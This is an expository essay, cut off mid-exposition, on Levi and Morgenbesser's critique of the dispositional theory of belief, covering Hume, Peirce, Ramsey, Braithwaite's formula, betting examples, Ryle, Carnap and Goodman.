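# Belief as disposition: Levi and Morgenbesser's account and what it implies for artificial agents

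## What does it mean to say that a belief is a disposition?

The American philosophers Isaac Levi and Sidney Morgenbesser published "Belief and Disposition" in 1964, in the first volume of the *American Philosophical Quarterly*. Raimo Tuomela reprinted it in *Dispositions*, a 1978 collection of papers. The article is about the dispositional thesis, the claim that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. For example, someone who believes that it is going to rain takes an umbrella when she goes out. According to the thesis, her belief just is her readiness to do that and similar things.

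Morgenbesser (1921–2004) joined Columbia University's philosophy department in 1955, and Levi (born 1930) succeeded him in its John Dewey chair in 1992. The thesis that belief is a disposition to act belongs to pragmatism, the American school that explains ideas by their bearing on conduct and inquiry. Levi and Morgenbesser thought the thesis clearly improved on the theory it had displaced and mattered for psychology and the theory of inference. If drawing a conclusion means acquiring a disposition to act, then rules for reasoning well become rules for acting well. But they complained that the thesis's defenders seldom explained what "disposition to" means or which problem the thesis was meant to solve, and they set out to reinterpret it.

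### Hume's lively idea

The dispositional account displaced David Hume's theory of belief. In the eighteenth century, Hume asked how believing something differs from merely thinking of it, and he answered that a belief is a lively idea. A person can think of a friend's arrival without believing that the friend has arrived. On Hume's view, when she does believe it, the same thought comes to her with more force. H. H. Price pointed out in his Gifford Lectures that Hume's "idea" can mean a mental image, a concept or a proposition, and that it makes no sense to speak of believing an image. Read charitably, Hume meant that a proposition strikes the believer's mind vividly. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, finds similar views still current in the late nineteenth century, in Cardinal Newman's account of belief as mental assent and Walter Bagehot's "emotion of conviction".

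The theory is attractive partly because it explains how people know what they believe. A person can find out whether she believes a proposition, and how strongly, just by considering it and noticing how it seems to her.

The view that belief is a lively thought has trouble explaining beliefs that nobody is thinking about. In *The Dispositional Analysis*, one of his Gifford Lectures, Price gives the example of his own belief that Rome was founded in 753 BC. He had held it since his schooldays but thought of it only now and then. If the belief were the lively thought, he would have lost it each time his attention moved elsewhere, and everyone would lose most of their beliefs on falling asleep. People also hold beliefs they have never put into words or thoughts. A woman crossing a road believes the surface will bear her weight, though the idea has probably never occurred to her. O'Hear (1970),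 in *Belief*, rejected every theory that makes belief a mental event, arguing that such theories cannot deal satisfactorily with implicit and unformulated beliefs.

Philosophers therefore distinguish two uses of the word "belief": occurrent and dispositional, or standing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath and is consciously thinking that birds are cute. When she turns to something else, it becomes a standing belief.

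Levi and Morgenbesser used "occurrent" mainly for words that describe a change, such as "becomes red" in contrast to "is red", or a fleeting change, such as "flashes" in contrast to "beams". A state can be brief without being occurrent. They noted that an iron bar may be magnetic for only a short time, although being magnetic is a stock example of a disposition. A belief can be a short-lived disposition too. In Price's example, a motorist on a hot afternoon believes for a second or two that there is water on the road ahead, then recognises a mirage.

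A follower of Hume can accept all this and still defend the lively idea. She can say that a sleeping man believes that Rome dates from 753 BC because the proposition would strike him forcefully if he thought of it. On her account the event is primary, and the standing belief is a disposition to undergo it. Both theories therefore grant that people have dispositional beliefs, but they disagree about what a belief disposes a person to do or undergo. The dispositional theorist denies that any event, however lively, is itself a believing. Price compared belief with fear. A man afraid of adders has a lasting disposition, but he also feels actual fear when he meets one, and the word "fear" covers both. The dispositional theorist holds that "believe" refers only to the disposition. Acquiring or losing a belief is an event, as is acquiring or losing a taste for oysters, but the belief, like the taste,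 is something a person has in between.

### The vocabulary of a fragile glass

The usual model for a disposition is a physical one. A glass is fragile: it is disposed to shatter when something strikes it. The blow is the stimulus and the shattering is the response, which philosophers also call the manifestation. Nothing need ever strike the glass for it to be fragile. Two cups may sit on a shelf for a century, behaving identically, and yet one of them is fragile and the other is not, because of what each would do. This reference to merely possible behaviour is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) identifies as the puzzling feature of dispositions, and it explains why philosophers have tried to analyse them with conditional sentences. The simplest analysis runs as follows:

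*A thing is disposed to give response R to stimulus S if and only if it would give R if S occurred.*

Most everyday words for dispositions stand for many such conditionals. Price's rubber band is elastic, which means that it would return to about its old length if someone stretched and released it, and to about its old shape if someone bent it. These conditionals hold only for a period, because strong sunlight will ruin the band in a few days. Everyday words also leave the stimulus and response unstated. "Fragile" doesn't specify them the way "disposed to break in response to a blow" does, and it is unclear whether twisting counts as a stimulus, or whether a clean crack or the collapse of a house of cards counts as a response. "Believes" is like "fragile" in this respect, so a theory of belief has to specify what triggers the disposition and what happens then.

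A blow alone does not explain the breakage, since the same blow leaves a steel cup whole. Something about the glass, presumably its internal structure, has to be there before the blow and combine with it. Such lasting features are the standing conditions of the response. They have a natural place in what philosophers of science call a covering law explanation, which explains an event by deriving it from a general law together with the circumstances. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the best-known account of this kind of explanation in the 1940s. For the glass it might go:

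1. Whenever something with structure K receives a sharp blow, it shatters.
2. This glass had structure K and received a sharp blow at noon.
3. Therefore the glass shattered at noon.

People explained breakages long before they knew anything about structure K. They said that the glass broke because it was fragile, which amounts to replacing "with structure K" in the law with "fragile". If "fragile" means only "such as to shatter when struck", the law becomes true by definition and the explanation seems to explain nothing. To answer this difficulty, Levi and Morgenbesser propose that the word is a placeholder for standing conditions that inquiry has yet to specify.

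If belief is a disposition, it also follows that we have to infer what people believe, even ourselves, which Price thought might disturb people. Nobody can see that a rubber band is elastic by looking at it. They have to infer it from what that band, or others like it, have done. Similarly, "She believes that p" becomes an inductive hypothesis about one person over a limited stretch of time, of the same logical type as a claim about how many miles a particular car does to the gallon. The believer may have more evidence than her neighbours, but she doesn't have the direct access to her beliefs that she would have under Hume's theory.

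### Bain and Peirce

The Scottish philosopher and psychologist Alexander Bain shifted the account of belief from feeling to action, writing in 1859 that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions". An animal with water at its lips needs no belief in order to drink, because drinking relieves its thirst directly and the relief keeps it drinking. But when a thirsty animal runs to a distant brook, neither the running nor the sight of the water relieves its thirst, yet it runs as hard as if they did. Bain held that belief sustains such intermediate actions, which have no reward of their own and make sense only because one thing leads to another. He also argued that the opposite of belief is doubt rather than disbelief. At a fork in the road, a man who believes that the left branch leads home and disbelieves that the right one does is in a single state of certainty and walks on,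 whereas a man in doubt stands still, or starts and turns back.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, encountered Bain's idea through the Metaphysical Club, a discussion group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One of its members, Nicholas St. John Green, repeatedly urged Bain's definition of belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act". Looking back in 1907, Peirce called pragmatism scarcely more than a corollary of that definition.

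Peirce called belief a habit, mostly unconscious, that lasts until some surprise disturbs it. Engel shows how much Peirce added to Bain's account by calling belief a habit. For Peirce, a habit involves a general law about what a person would do, which no finite list of past actions exhausts. The belief that fire is dangerous, for example, covers fires that will never break out. Peirce took this conditional element, which the glass also has, to be a real feature of the world and not just a way of talking.

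Peirce also saw that most habits are not beliefs, and he named two features that distinguish those that are. The first is that a belief affects what we imagine ourselves doing. A man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first will probably not picture this when he imagines dressing, but if he believes that fire is dangerous and imagines flames bursting out beside him, he also imagines himself jumping back. Imagination affects action too, since someone who decides in imagination how to act in an emergency will act differently if the emergency comes. The second feature is a connection with truth, which Peirce expressed in a 1904 text by describing belief as a habit of acting in ways "productive of desired results only if the proposition is true".

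Peirce meant "effects" to include further thoughts and beliefs as well as bodily actions, so he was not a behaviourist. He took full belief to be a willingness to act on a proposition in "vital crises", and he thought that belief in this sense had no place in pure science. A scientist who puts a proposition on a provisional list of premises need not be willing to act on it in such crises.

### Ramsey's chicken

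The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the clearest statement of the connection between action and truth in his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore. Ramsey remarked that one can say a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous and mean only that it leaves such caterpillars alone because of unpleasant experiences with them. Engel sets out the chicken's situation as a table of two possible actions and two possible states of the world.

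| | The caterpillar is poisonous | The caterpillar is edible |
|---|---|---|
| **The chicken eats it** | Upset stomach | Good dinner |
| **The chicken leaves it alone** | No upset stomach | Missed dinner |

In the bottom row, the chicken leaves the caterpillar alone. This is the better course if the caterpillar is poisonous, because the chicken avoids an upset stomach, and the worse course if it is edible, because the chicken misses a dinner. So leaving it alone is useful if and only if the caterpillar is poisonous. Ramsey generalised from this: any set of actions that is useful if and only if *p* is true might count as a belief that *p*. Leaving the caterpillar alone is then the belief that it is poisonous, and eating it would be the belief that it is edible.

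Peirce's formula of 1904 made the truth of the proposition necessary for success, while Ramsey's makes it sufficient as well. This stronger condition lets us work out the content of the belief from the table. We look for the state of the world in which the action succeeds, and that is the state the chicken believes to obtain.

Under this definition, usefulness determines which belief the chicken has, but not whether that belief is true. The belief is true if the caterpillar is poisonous, and Ramsey thought there was nothing more to truth than that. The definition therefore differs from the doctrine that truth is usefulness, which critics attributed to the pragmatist William James.

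But usefulness depends on what the agent wants. If a chicken wanted a stomach ache, every entry in the table would be reversed, and its abstaining would no longer express the same belief. In Engel's example, leaving an umbrella at home in the rain is a failure for someone who wants to stay dry but a success for someone who wants to dance in the wet. On Ramsey's behalf, Engel proposes identifying the content of a belief with whatever condition guarantees success across all the desires that might combine with the belief.

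It is unclear how far Ramsey meant to take the chicken example. Engel treats him as a thoroughgoing dispositionalist, for whom belief has no special tie to conscious feeling. But in *Facts and Propositions*, Ramsey immediately sets aside the chicken's kind of belief and turns to beliefs that people express in words. He describes these as words accompanied by a feeling of belief, though he lets the reader substitute another term for "feeling". He still holds that beliefs matter for their causes and, above all, their effects. He adds that believing a proposition does not always produce the same action, and may produce action only in particular circumstances.

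Ramsey also used action to measure belief that falls short of certainty. By this measure, someone willing to stake three pounds to win one if tomorrow is dry has a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1) of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, that it will be dry. Engel notes that this betting measure is separate from the chicken's definition, because the success of an action does not reveal a degree of belief. For example, a traveller who gives even odds that a distant bar serves a good caipirinha, and who does not care to walk far, may stay in his hotel, where the success of his action does not depend on the bar.

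### Braithwaite's formula

Richard Braithwaite, Ramsey's friend and editor, turned these suggestions into an explicit definition in "The Nature of Believing" (1932–33) and returned to it in "Belief and Action" (1946). The core of the definition, as Engel quotes it, is that believing *p* is being "disposed to act as if *p* were true".

In the earlier paper, on Price's reading, Braithwaite added a condition to the disposition: a person is now believing *p* if she has the disposition and is also entertaining *p*, that is, has it before her mind. Price preferred to discuss a purer theory, but he agreed that entertaining had to play some part. For centuries, for example, people ate as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them, but they believed nothing about vitamins because nobody had the concept. A drawback of the requirement is that it excludes Ramsey's chicken, unless chickens can entertain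 propositions, as well as the unformulated beliefs that caused problems for Hume.

The disposition itself has two further parts, one outside the believer and one inside. Outside are the external circumstances, which provide an occasion for acting on *p*. Inside are what Braithwaite called the "springs of action": the needs, desires, motives and drives that the believer has when the occasion comes. Put together, the formula comes to roughly this:

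*A person who believes that p will, in external circumstances that call for it, act in a way that would satisfy her springs of action if p were true.*

Price shows why a dispositional account of belief has to mention the springs of action. A man says he believes that coal gas and air make an explosive mixture. He smells something odd in his cellar and strikes a match there, causing an explosion. If he wanted to avoid an explosion, his action suggests that he didn't believe what he said about gas. But if he wanted the insurance money, or could no longer stand the architecture of his house, he did what a believer would do. Without some assumption about what he wanted, his action is not evidence for or against the belief.

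Braithwaite treated the springs of action as real internal states that help to cause behaviour. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), used dispositions to avoid appealing to inner states. Levi and Morgenbesser later criticised both versions. They used "action" in a rough, traditional sense to mean bodily movement that can be explained by its goal. They also stated the kind of law that a dispositional account would need if beliefs were to explain actions as structure K explains the broken glass: whenever anyone has beliefs B and motives M in environment E, and meets with stimulus S, that person performs act A. They doubted that anyone knew a true law of this form, at least without a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clause. They assumed such a law for the sake of discussion, since defenders of the thesis allowed themselves the same simplification.

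## Why did Levi and Morgenbesser reject the earlier versions?

Levi and Morgenbesser saw two virtues in the dispositional thesis, but also three defects. They objected that its terms were unclear, that the problem it was meant to solve was left unstated, and that even when a defender did state the problem, the thesis seemed to do little to solve it.

They make this last complaint against four philosophers with different aims. Braithwaite hoped to explain belief without relying on intentionality, a mind's directedness toward what it thinks about. Ryle wanted to explain mental words without supposing that hidden events lie behind behaviour. Rudolf Carnap and Nelson Goodman each tried to explain disposition words in general, using a vocabulary he found less puzzling.

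### Belief and the size of the stakes

On Braithwaite's formula, a person who believes *p* acts in ways that would satisfy her desires if *p* were true. Someone who infers *p* therefore acquires a disposition to act in those ways. Whether she ought to infer *p* then depends on whether she ought to have that disposition, which depends on what she stands to gain or lose as well as on her evidence. Levi and Morgenbesser observed that this makes rational belief a function of whatever controls rational action. This is odd, because the price a letter would fetch, for example, has no bearing on whether it is genuine. A historian who wants to know that should examine the ink and the handwriting.

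Levi and Morgenbesser tested the thesis with bets. This example reconstructs their argument from their notes, but the numbers are not theirs. Ann has a credence of 0.95 that her train leaves at noon, and she wants to win some money. A friend offers her one of two bets on the noon departure.

| | Train leaves at noon | Train does not leave at noon | Value to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small bet** | Wins 1 | Loses 10 | +0.45 |
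| **Large bet** | Wins 1 | Loses 100 | −4.05 |

The value of each bet is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by Ann's credence. The small bet is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, and the large one 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05. If Ann is rational, she accepts the small bet and refuses the large one. But both bets win if the train leaves at noon, so someone acting as if it will would accept both. So according to Braithwaite's formula, Ann behaves like a believer when her friend offers the small bet and like a non-believer when he offers the large one, although she has learned nothing about trains in between.

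The same thing happens at every credence short of certainty. For a person with credence *c*, a bet that wins *W* or loses *L* is worth taking when *cW* is greater than (1 − *c*)*L*, or equivalently when *L*/*W* is less than *c*/(1 − *c*). That limit is 19 at a credence of 0.95 and 999 at 0.999, so even at 0.999 it isn't worth risking a thousand to win one.

Braithwaite's account therefore gives Ann either too few beliefs or too many. If believing *p* requires a readiness to act as if *p* were true whatever the stakes, she believes only what she is certain of. If readiness at some stakes is enough, she also believes things she thinks very unlikely. For example, she would accept a bet against the noon departure that wins 100 or loses 1, because its expected value is 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1 = 4.05. She would then believe both that the train leaves at noon and that it doesn't.

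Ann's fear of losing 100 affects what she does only because she allows that *p* may be false. She would lose the 100 only if the train didn't leave at noon, so someone acting as if it did would have no loss to fear. A defender of the formula therefore can't explain her refusal by her springs of action alone, even though the formula takes them into account.

Another reply is to fix the stakes, so that a believer is someone who would act as if *p* were true when the risk is of some standard size. This settles Ann's case, but the formula gives no reason for choosing one size of risk over another. At even stakes, for instance, anyone whose credence is above one half counts as a believer. Few people would say that someone believes a coin will land heads just because she knows it is slightly weighted that way.

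A more promising reply is to drop the words "as if *p* were true". Ann then has a single stable disposition to accept bets on the noon departure when she risks less than 19 times what she could win, and to refuse them when she risks more. The stakes affect only how she acts on that disposition. This is Ramsey's way of measuring belief, and it preserves the idea that Ann's state of mind is a disposition to act. But it describes a credence of 0.95 and does not settle whether Ann believes that her train leaves at noon, which is the question Braithwaite's formula was supposed to answer.

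Price suggested another way to widen the thesis. In the Gifford Lectures, he observed that acting as if a proposition were true amounts to using it as a premise in practical reasoning, and he asked why only practical reasoning should count, since people draw all kinds of inferences from what they believe. O'Hear similarly criticised behaviourism for reducing speculative concerns to practical ones. If readiness to draw theoretical conclusions also counts, something about Ann may stay the same across the two bets, because in both cases she uses the noon departure to work out when the train will reach the coast. But a defender of the thesis would still need to explain why she stops using that premise when she considers the large bet.

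Levi and Morgenbesser thought their test was fair, even though Braithwaite could protest that he was defining sincere belief and had left open when a belief is rational. A definition of belief, combined with an account of rational action, has consequences for rational belief whether or not anyone intended them. The objection also doesn't depend on Braithwaite's wish to do without intentionality, so it applies to similar analyses with other purposes. Levi and Morgenbesser claimed only that it held for the typical analyses of their time, and called it debatable whether it held for every conceivable one.

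Levi and Morgenbesser also hesitated to apply the argument to every contingent proposition, meaning one that could have been either true or false, because it is unclear what a bet on a universal generalisation amounts to. Someone who bets that all swans are white loses when a black swan turns up, but she may never be able to show that she has won. They thought Braithwaite's analysis worked poorly for universal generalisations anyway.

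### Jeffrey's vaccine

Ann's problem can come up whenever anyone acts under uncertainty, not only when they bet. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) supports this with the example of a man wondering whether the ice on Lake Carnegie is thick enough to skate on. If the man proposes a bet about the ice, he can adjust the stakes to match his credence. If he tries the ice, the stakes are fixed, since he gets an afternoon's skating if he is right and a soaking if he is wrong. He is then in the same position as a gambler at a racetrack, who can't set the odds and simply decides whether to accept those on offer.

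Jeffrey was responding to an argument that Richard Rudner made in 1953, and that C. West Churchman and Braithwaite had also made in some form. Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements in their work as scientists.

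Jeffrey compares a batch of polio vaccine with a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. Suppose tests on samples make it equally probable that each batch is free of defects. That probability might be high enough for us to accept the ball bearings but too low for us to accept the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine would be much worse.

Jeffrey then asked what determines how serious a mistake is. The hypothesis that a vaccine contains no active polio virus doesn't specify what the vaccine will be used for. A doctor may want to inoculate children, while a vet may want to inoculate pet monkeys, and the same probability could justify treating the monkeys but not the children. The harms and benefits of "accepting the hypothesis" are therefore undefined until someone specifies which action depends on it. Adopting the most cautious standard doesn't help, because it would give the vet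 the wrong answer. The problem is worse for scientific laws, because they bear on many different decisions, and the harm an error would do varies widely among them. Jeffrey quotes the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who allowed that an action may be the one we would choose if we knew a hypothesis to be true, but added that "this connection cannot turn into an identification".

Jeffrey concluded that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. They should supply probabilities and let the doctor and the vet each combine these with what they have at stake. He admitted that this view had serious difficulties. It presupposes a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines the probability of a hypothesis. It also bears no resemblance to the ordinary conception of science, since books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching probabilities. Rudner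 had also objected that a scientist who assigns a probability thereby accepts the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that sort either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view.

Levi and Morgenbesser cite Jeffrey's discussion of the vaccine and remark that their own analysis differs from his. Judging from the view they target, the difference is most likely in what they give up. If accepting a hypothesis means being ready to act on it, then no single decision to accept it can suit both the doctor and the vet, and Jeffrey inferred that science should do without acceptance. But one can instead keep acceptance and deny that it is readiness to act, so that the stakes are a problem only for Braithwaite's definition of belief. A researcher might then believe that the vaccine is free of virus, as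 her answer to the question she was investigating, without committing anyone to injecting children with it.

A defender of Jeffrey's view could reasonably ask what the researcher's belief adds to a high probability, if probabilities and stakes are enough to settle what the doctor and the vet should do. The objection from stakes is strong against Braithwaite's formula as he wrote it, but it can't by itself show that belief is more than credence. Levi pursued that question in his later work.

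### Actions and their goals

Braithwaite's attempt to define belief without intentionality, the directedness of the mind, has a separate problem with the word "act". A man who dives into a lake acts, but a man who slips and falls in does not. The obvious way to distinguish them is to say that the diver meant to enter the water, but a definition of belief that relies on what people mean to do already assumes intentionality.

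Levi and Morgenbesser assumed that Braithwaite would explain action as goal-directed behaviour, using one of the definitions that scientists and philosophers had developed since the 1940s. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), proposed an early one with Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that such definitions rely on two signs of a goal. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise prevent it from reaching that end. The system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water meets both conditions. When the concentration rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, a process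 that can be described without mentioning a mind.

Israel Scheffler questioned definitions of this kind in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958), and Levi and Morgenbesser cite him against Braithwaite. It is difficult to identify the goal of an action without mentioning what the agent thinks or wants. For example, a cat may crouch at a mousehole after the mouse has left. The cat is trying to catch a mouse, but there is no mouse in the hole to guide its movements. The natural explanation is that the cat believes there is one. Braithwaite can't use this explanation because he uses goal-directed action to define belief.

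Bedau points out that things with no goals also pass the behavioural tests. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any direction, and returns again if someone pushes it away, so its behaviour is both plastic and persistent. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau replies with two pendulums that meet this requirement but have no goals. One hangs from a rubber band, so its motion depends on both gravity and the local temperature, which changes the band's length. The other is steel and has a magnet underneath it, in case the rule is that two independent forces must return the system to its goal.

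These cases count against particular definitions of goal-directed behaviour, but they don't prove that every successful definition has to mention the mind. Bedau blames these failures on the attempt to define goals without mentioning values. A defender of Braithwaite could follow him by saying that the kidneys have a goal because a steady level of water is good for the animal, whereas lying at the bottom of the bowl does the marble no good. This would avoid mental content, but the defender would then have to explain "good for" in acceptable terms. According to *Goal attributions in biology*, debates about animal cognition use "goal-directed behaviour" to mean behaviour that results from a mental representation of the goal. That definition would not help Braithwaite, because it brings intentionality back. A theorist who doesn't want to explain intentionality away can ignore the difficulty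 and define belief as a disposition to perform intentional actions.

### Ryle's circle

Ryle, who did not want to appeal to internal states, treated both beliefs and motives as dispositions. In *The Concept of Mind* he held that ascribing a disposition to something says only what it is liable to do or undergo when some condition holds, not what state it is in now. Levi and Morgenbesser argued that his approach leads to circularities that Braithwaite's avoids.

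An example in Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, makes it possible to reconstruct the circle. Part of what it means to say that a man believes his boss is coming to dinner might be this:

*If he wants to please his boss, and knows that his boss likes Scotch and that he has none, he will buy some.*

The conditional links the belief to a purchase only if the man wants to please his boss. Ryle must therefore analyse that want too, as another conditional about behaviour. Wanting to please his boss would mean, among other things, that the man would buy Scotch if he believed that his boss was coming to dinner and liked Scotch. The analysis of the belief thus mentions the want and vice versa, so substituting one analysis into the other never yields a description of behaviour alone. The man's knowledge of his boss's tastes, which also appears in the conditional, raises the same problem.

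The circle also makes it hard to infer beliefs from behaviour. If the man buys no Scotch, he may lack either the belief or the wish, and his behaviour does not show which, just as striking a match did not show what Price's man in the cellar believed about gas. Braithwaite escapes the circle because he treats desires as causes inside the person, so he can identify them in some other way and then define belief by what those desires lead to. This works well for a drive such as thirst, which a physiologist might recognise without asking what the animal believes. But a wish to please one's boss seems hard to identify without referring to beliefs about bosses and what pleases them.

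The objection defeats any attempt to define mental words one at a time in terms of behaviour. The best-known reply is to define them all together. Engel describes this functionalist approach, on which a belief is a potential cause of action whose role depends on the person's other beliefs, desires and inferences. The standard way to remove the circle is to write down everything the theory claims about beliefs, desires, perception and action, and then replace each mental word with a variable. A person has a mind of this kind if she has states that are related to each other, and to what she perceives and does, in the way the theory describes. Her belief is whichever state has the role that the theory gave to belief. The definition contains no mental words, so it is not circular. But in its usual form it says that internal states cause the person's behaviour, which is what Ryle wanted to avoid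 saying.

Another way to defend Ryle is to stop looking for a definition in terms of behaviour. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, this indefinitely long list includes a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. He compares this to calling someone smart, which people do without being able to specify completely how a smart person would think and act. Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to feel, and he does not try to reduce belief to something non-mental, so circularity among mental terms does not harm his account. But the account does less than Ryle wanted, and someone who still hoped to replace talk of minds with talk of behaviour could fairly repeat Levi and Morgenbesser's complaint that the gain is slight.

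### Dispositions and changes

Levi and Morgenbesser's other criticism of Ryle is that he persistently conflates the distinction between dispositional and non-dispositional words with the one between non-occurrent and occurrent words. The title of his chapter on the subject, "Dispositions and Occurrences", suggests that whatever is not an occurrence is a disposition. But "cubical" is non-occurrent, because it describes a lasting condition of a box, and people don't usually call that condition a disposition. "Becomes magnetic" is occurrent, because it describes a change in an iron bar, but the bar undergoes that change only by acquiring a disposition to attract iron.

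Ryle had good evidence that belief and knowledge are not occurrences. As he noted, it makes no sense to say that someone knew a fact for two minutes, stopped, and started again after a break. But this evidence doesn't support his further claim that talk of belief involves nothing inside the person, because something internal need not be an occurrence. The internal structure of a glass, for example, is not an occurrence.

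Alston identified a related gap in Ryle's reasoning. Even if the *concept* of a skill is purely dispositional, so that ascribing the skill means only that certain conditionals are true, the *state* that makes them true may have other features that aren't part of the concept. Ryle argued that because a skill is a disposition, it is "not a happening at all". This follows only if a state that satisfies a dispositional concept can't also involve something going on, and we can't establish that by analysing the concept.

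Ryle was less rigid than this criticism may suggest. He called some statements "semi-hypothetical", and he held that when we describe someone as minding what he is doing, we both report an actual occurrence and predict what he would do in other circumstances. Levi and Morgenbesser also restricted their discussion to belief in the non-occurrent sense, so they did not disagree with him about whether a belief is an episode. Their criticism is compatible with the claim that belief is a disposition, but it removes one of his reasons for thinking that nobody need ask what a disposition consists in.

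### Carnap's test

Carnap asked how scientists can use words for things people observe to introduce words for things nobody observes. In a 1956 paper on theoretical concepts, he described two ways of introducing a disposition word. The first uses what he called a reduction sentence, such as "If a thing is in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves". This defines "soluble" for things in water but leaves it undefined for everything else. The second defines the word outright with a conditional that holds by causal necessity. On this definition, a sugar lump is soluble if, given the laws of nature, being in water would make it dissolve. Levi and Morgenbesser remark that Ryle's account is roughly of this second kind.

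Carnap counted a word as a pure disposition word, rather than a theoretical term, only if the absence of the response when the stimulus occurs proves that the thing lacks the disposition. Levi and Morgenbesser replied that almost no word passes this test. A magnet attracts a nail, but it won't visibly move one that a carpenter has hammered into a plank, and nobody concludes that the magnet has lost its power. The claim that a magnet will move a nearby nail is therefore acceptable only with a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clause, and with that clause a missing response no longer proves that the disposition is absent. By Carnap's test, "magnetic" would then be a theoretical term, and so would virtually every other word that does not describe something observable.

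"Believes" has the same problem, because there is no single response that a believer has to give. In a case that Engel adapts from Ryle, a person who believes that the ice on a lake is thin may warn children to stay off it, but she may advise her worst enemy to walk across if she wants him dead.

Carnap could accept this result. His test is a proposal about how to use the words "pure disposition", and he might not be surprised that few words satisfy it. He already leaned towards treating psychological terms as theoretical, and Levi and Morgenbesser observe that what he wrote about them extends easily to belief. The objection is more serious for someone who wants to use Carnap's test to defend the dispositional thesis. If "believes" is a theoretical term, its meaning comes partly from a theory, and calling belief a disposition no longer gives us reason to expect a definition in terms of stimulus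 and response.

Carnap's terminology also departs from ordinary usage, in which "magnetic" and "fragile" are words for dispositions whether or not they pass the test. Levi and Morgenbesser thought he had virtually admitted this when he described expressions such as "reflector of electromagnetic waves" as "theoretical disposition terms".

### Goodman's threats and promises

In *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955), Goodman remarked that things are full of threats and promises. To call a bar magnetic is to say something about what it would do to iron filings that may never come near it. Goodman found this mysterious and hoped to explain dispositional words like "magnetic" using only "manifest" ones, which describe what actually happens to a thing.

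Levi and Morgenbesser replied that words for what happens can imply just as much about what would happen in other circumstances. If a bar becomes magnetic at noon, it would attract iron filings from then on. So if "is magnetic" is mysterious because of what it implies about filings that are nowhere near, "becomes magnetic" is mysterious for the same reason. Even a perfect translation of disposition words into words for what happens could therefore leave the mystery unexplained.

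Levi and Morgenbesser made a similar point about one of Goodman's own examples. As a first step towards replacing "flexible", Goodman proposed a long hyphenated predicate that applies to anything that bends under suitable pressure or is being inspected with a spectroscope. Levi and Morgenbesser asked what makes pressure suitable. A plastic ruler may bend when warm and snap when very cold, so pressure is suitable only in the right conditions, and these include lasting conditions such as being warm. The replacement therefore still depends on non-occurrent words. Treating the hyphenated expression as a single word would not help, because it would then be like "becomes magnetic", an occurrent word that also implies how a thing would behave under certain conditions.

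Levi and Morgenbesser acknowledged two of Goodman's defences. First, he agreed that many words that seem to describe occurrences also describe what can happen, and he concluded that the line between manifest and dispositional words shifts with the context. Second, the "things" in his discussion are brief temporal slices of objects, such as a ruler during one second, rather than objects that last. Levi and Morgenbesser found it unclear how he would separate manifest from dispositional words for such slices. They didn't object to the distinction depending on context, but they wanted to know which features of a context determine where the line falls. They suspected, but said they could not prove, that Goodman and Ryle were both drawing it between what people can observe and what they can't.

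Goodman could reply by choosing a vocabulary he finds clear, excluding "becomes magnetic" from it, and seeing how many dispositional words he can explain with what remains. The objection doesn't show that this project must fail. But he would need a reason for excluding "becomes magnetic", and he can't exclude it for being dispositional, since that is the notion he wants to explain. If his reason is that nobody can see a bar become magnetic, he has taken up Carnap's problem about observation, which is different from the problem of how things can contain threats and promises.

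Levi and Morgenbesser agreed that disposition words can be mysterious, but they thought that Goodman, and Ryle in some passages, had failed to identify the mystery. According to Persson's *Levi on the Reality of Dispositions* (2006), they thought it harmless to call a fish or a glass disposed to respond in a certain way when nobody knows the basis of the disposition. Doing so gives scientists a problem to work on. The mystery begins when people claim that the disposition has a basis although they know of none.

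## What account did they put in their place?

Levi and Morgenbesser kept the claim that a belief is a disposition but changed what it means to call something a disposition. Carnap and Goodman had tried to introduce disposition words by means of less puzzling ones. Levi and Morgenbesser looked at how people use these words and concluded that they serve to explain events before people know enough to explain them fully. On this view, a disposition word is a placeholder in a law for standing conditions that nobody has specified yet, and whoever uses it accepts that someone ought to specify them.

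### From a failed generalisation to a law

Levi set out the account most explicitly in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (2003), his contribution to *Real Metaphysics*, a volume honouring the philosopher Hugh Mellor. In his example, a tossed coin lands heads, and we want to know why it landed on one of its faces at all. The toss alone doesn't explain this. A covering law explanation would need the law that every tossed coin lands heads or tails, which is false because a thick coin can come to rest on its edge.

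The generalisation fails for some coins and holds for others, so we introduce an expression to mark the coins for which it holds. We say that they have a sure-fire disposition to land heads or tails. "Sure-fire" means that a coin with the disposition lands this way on every toss and not merely on most of them. We can then state a law without exceptions:

*∀x ∀t [D(x, t) → (T(x, t) → L(x, t))]*

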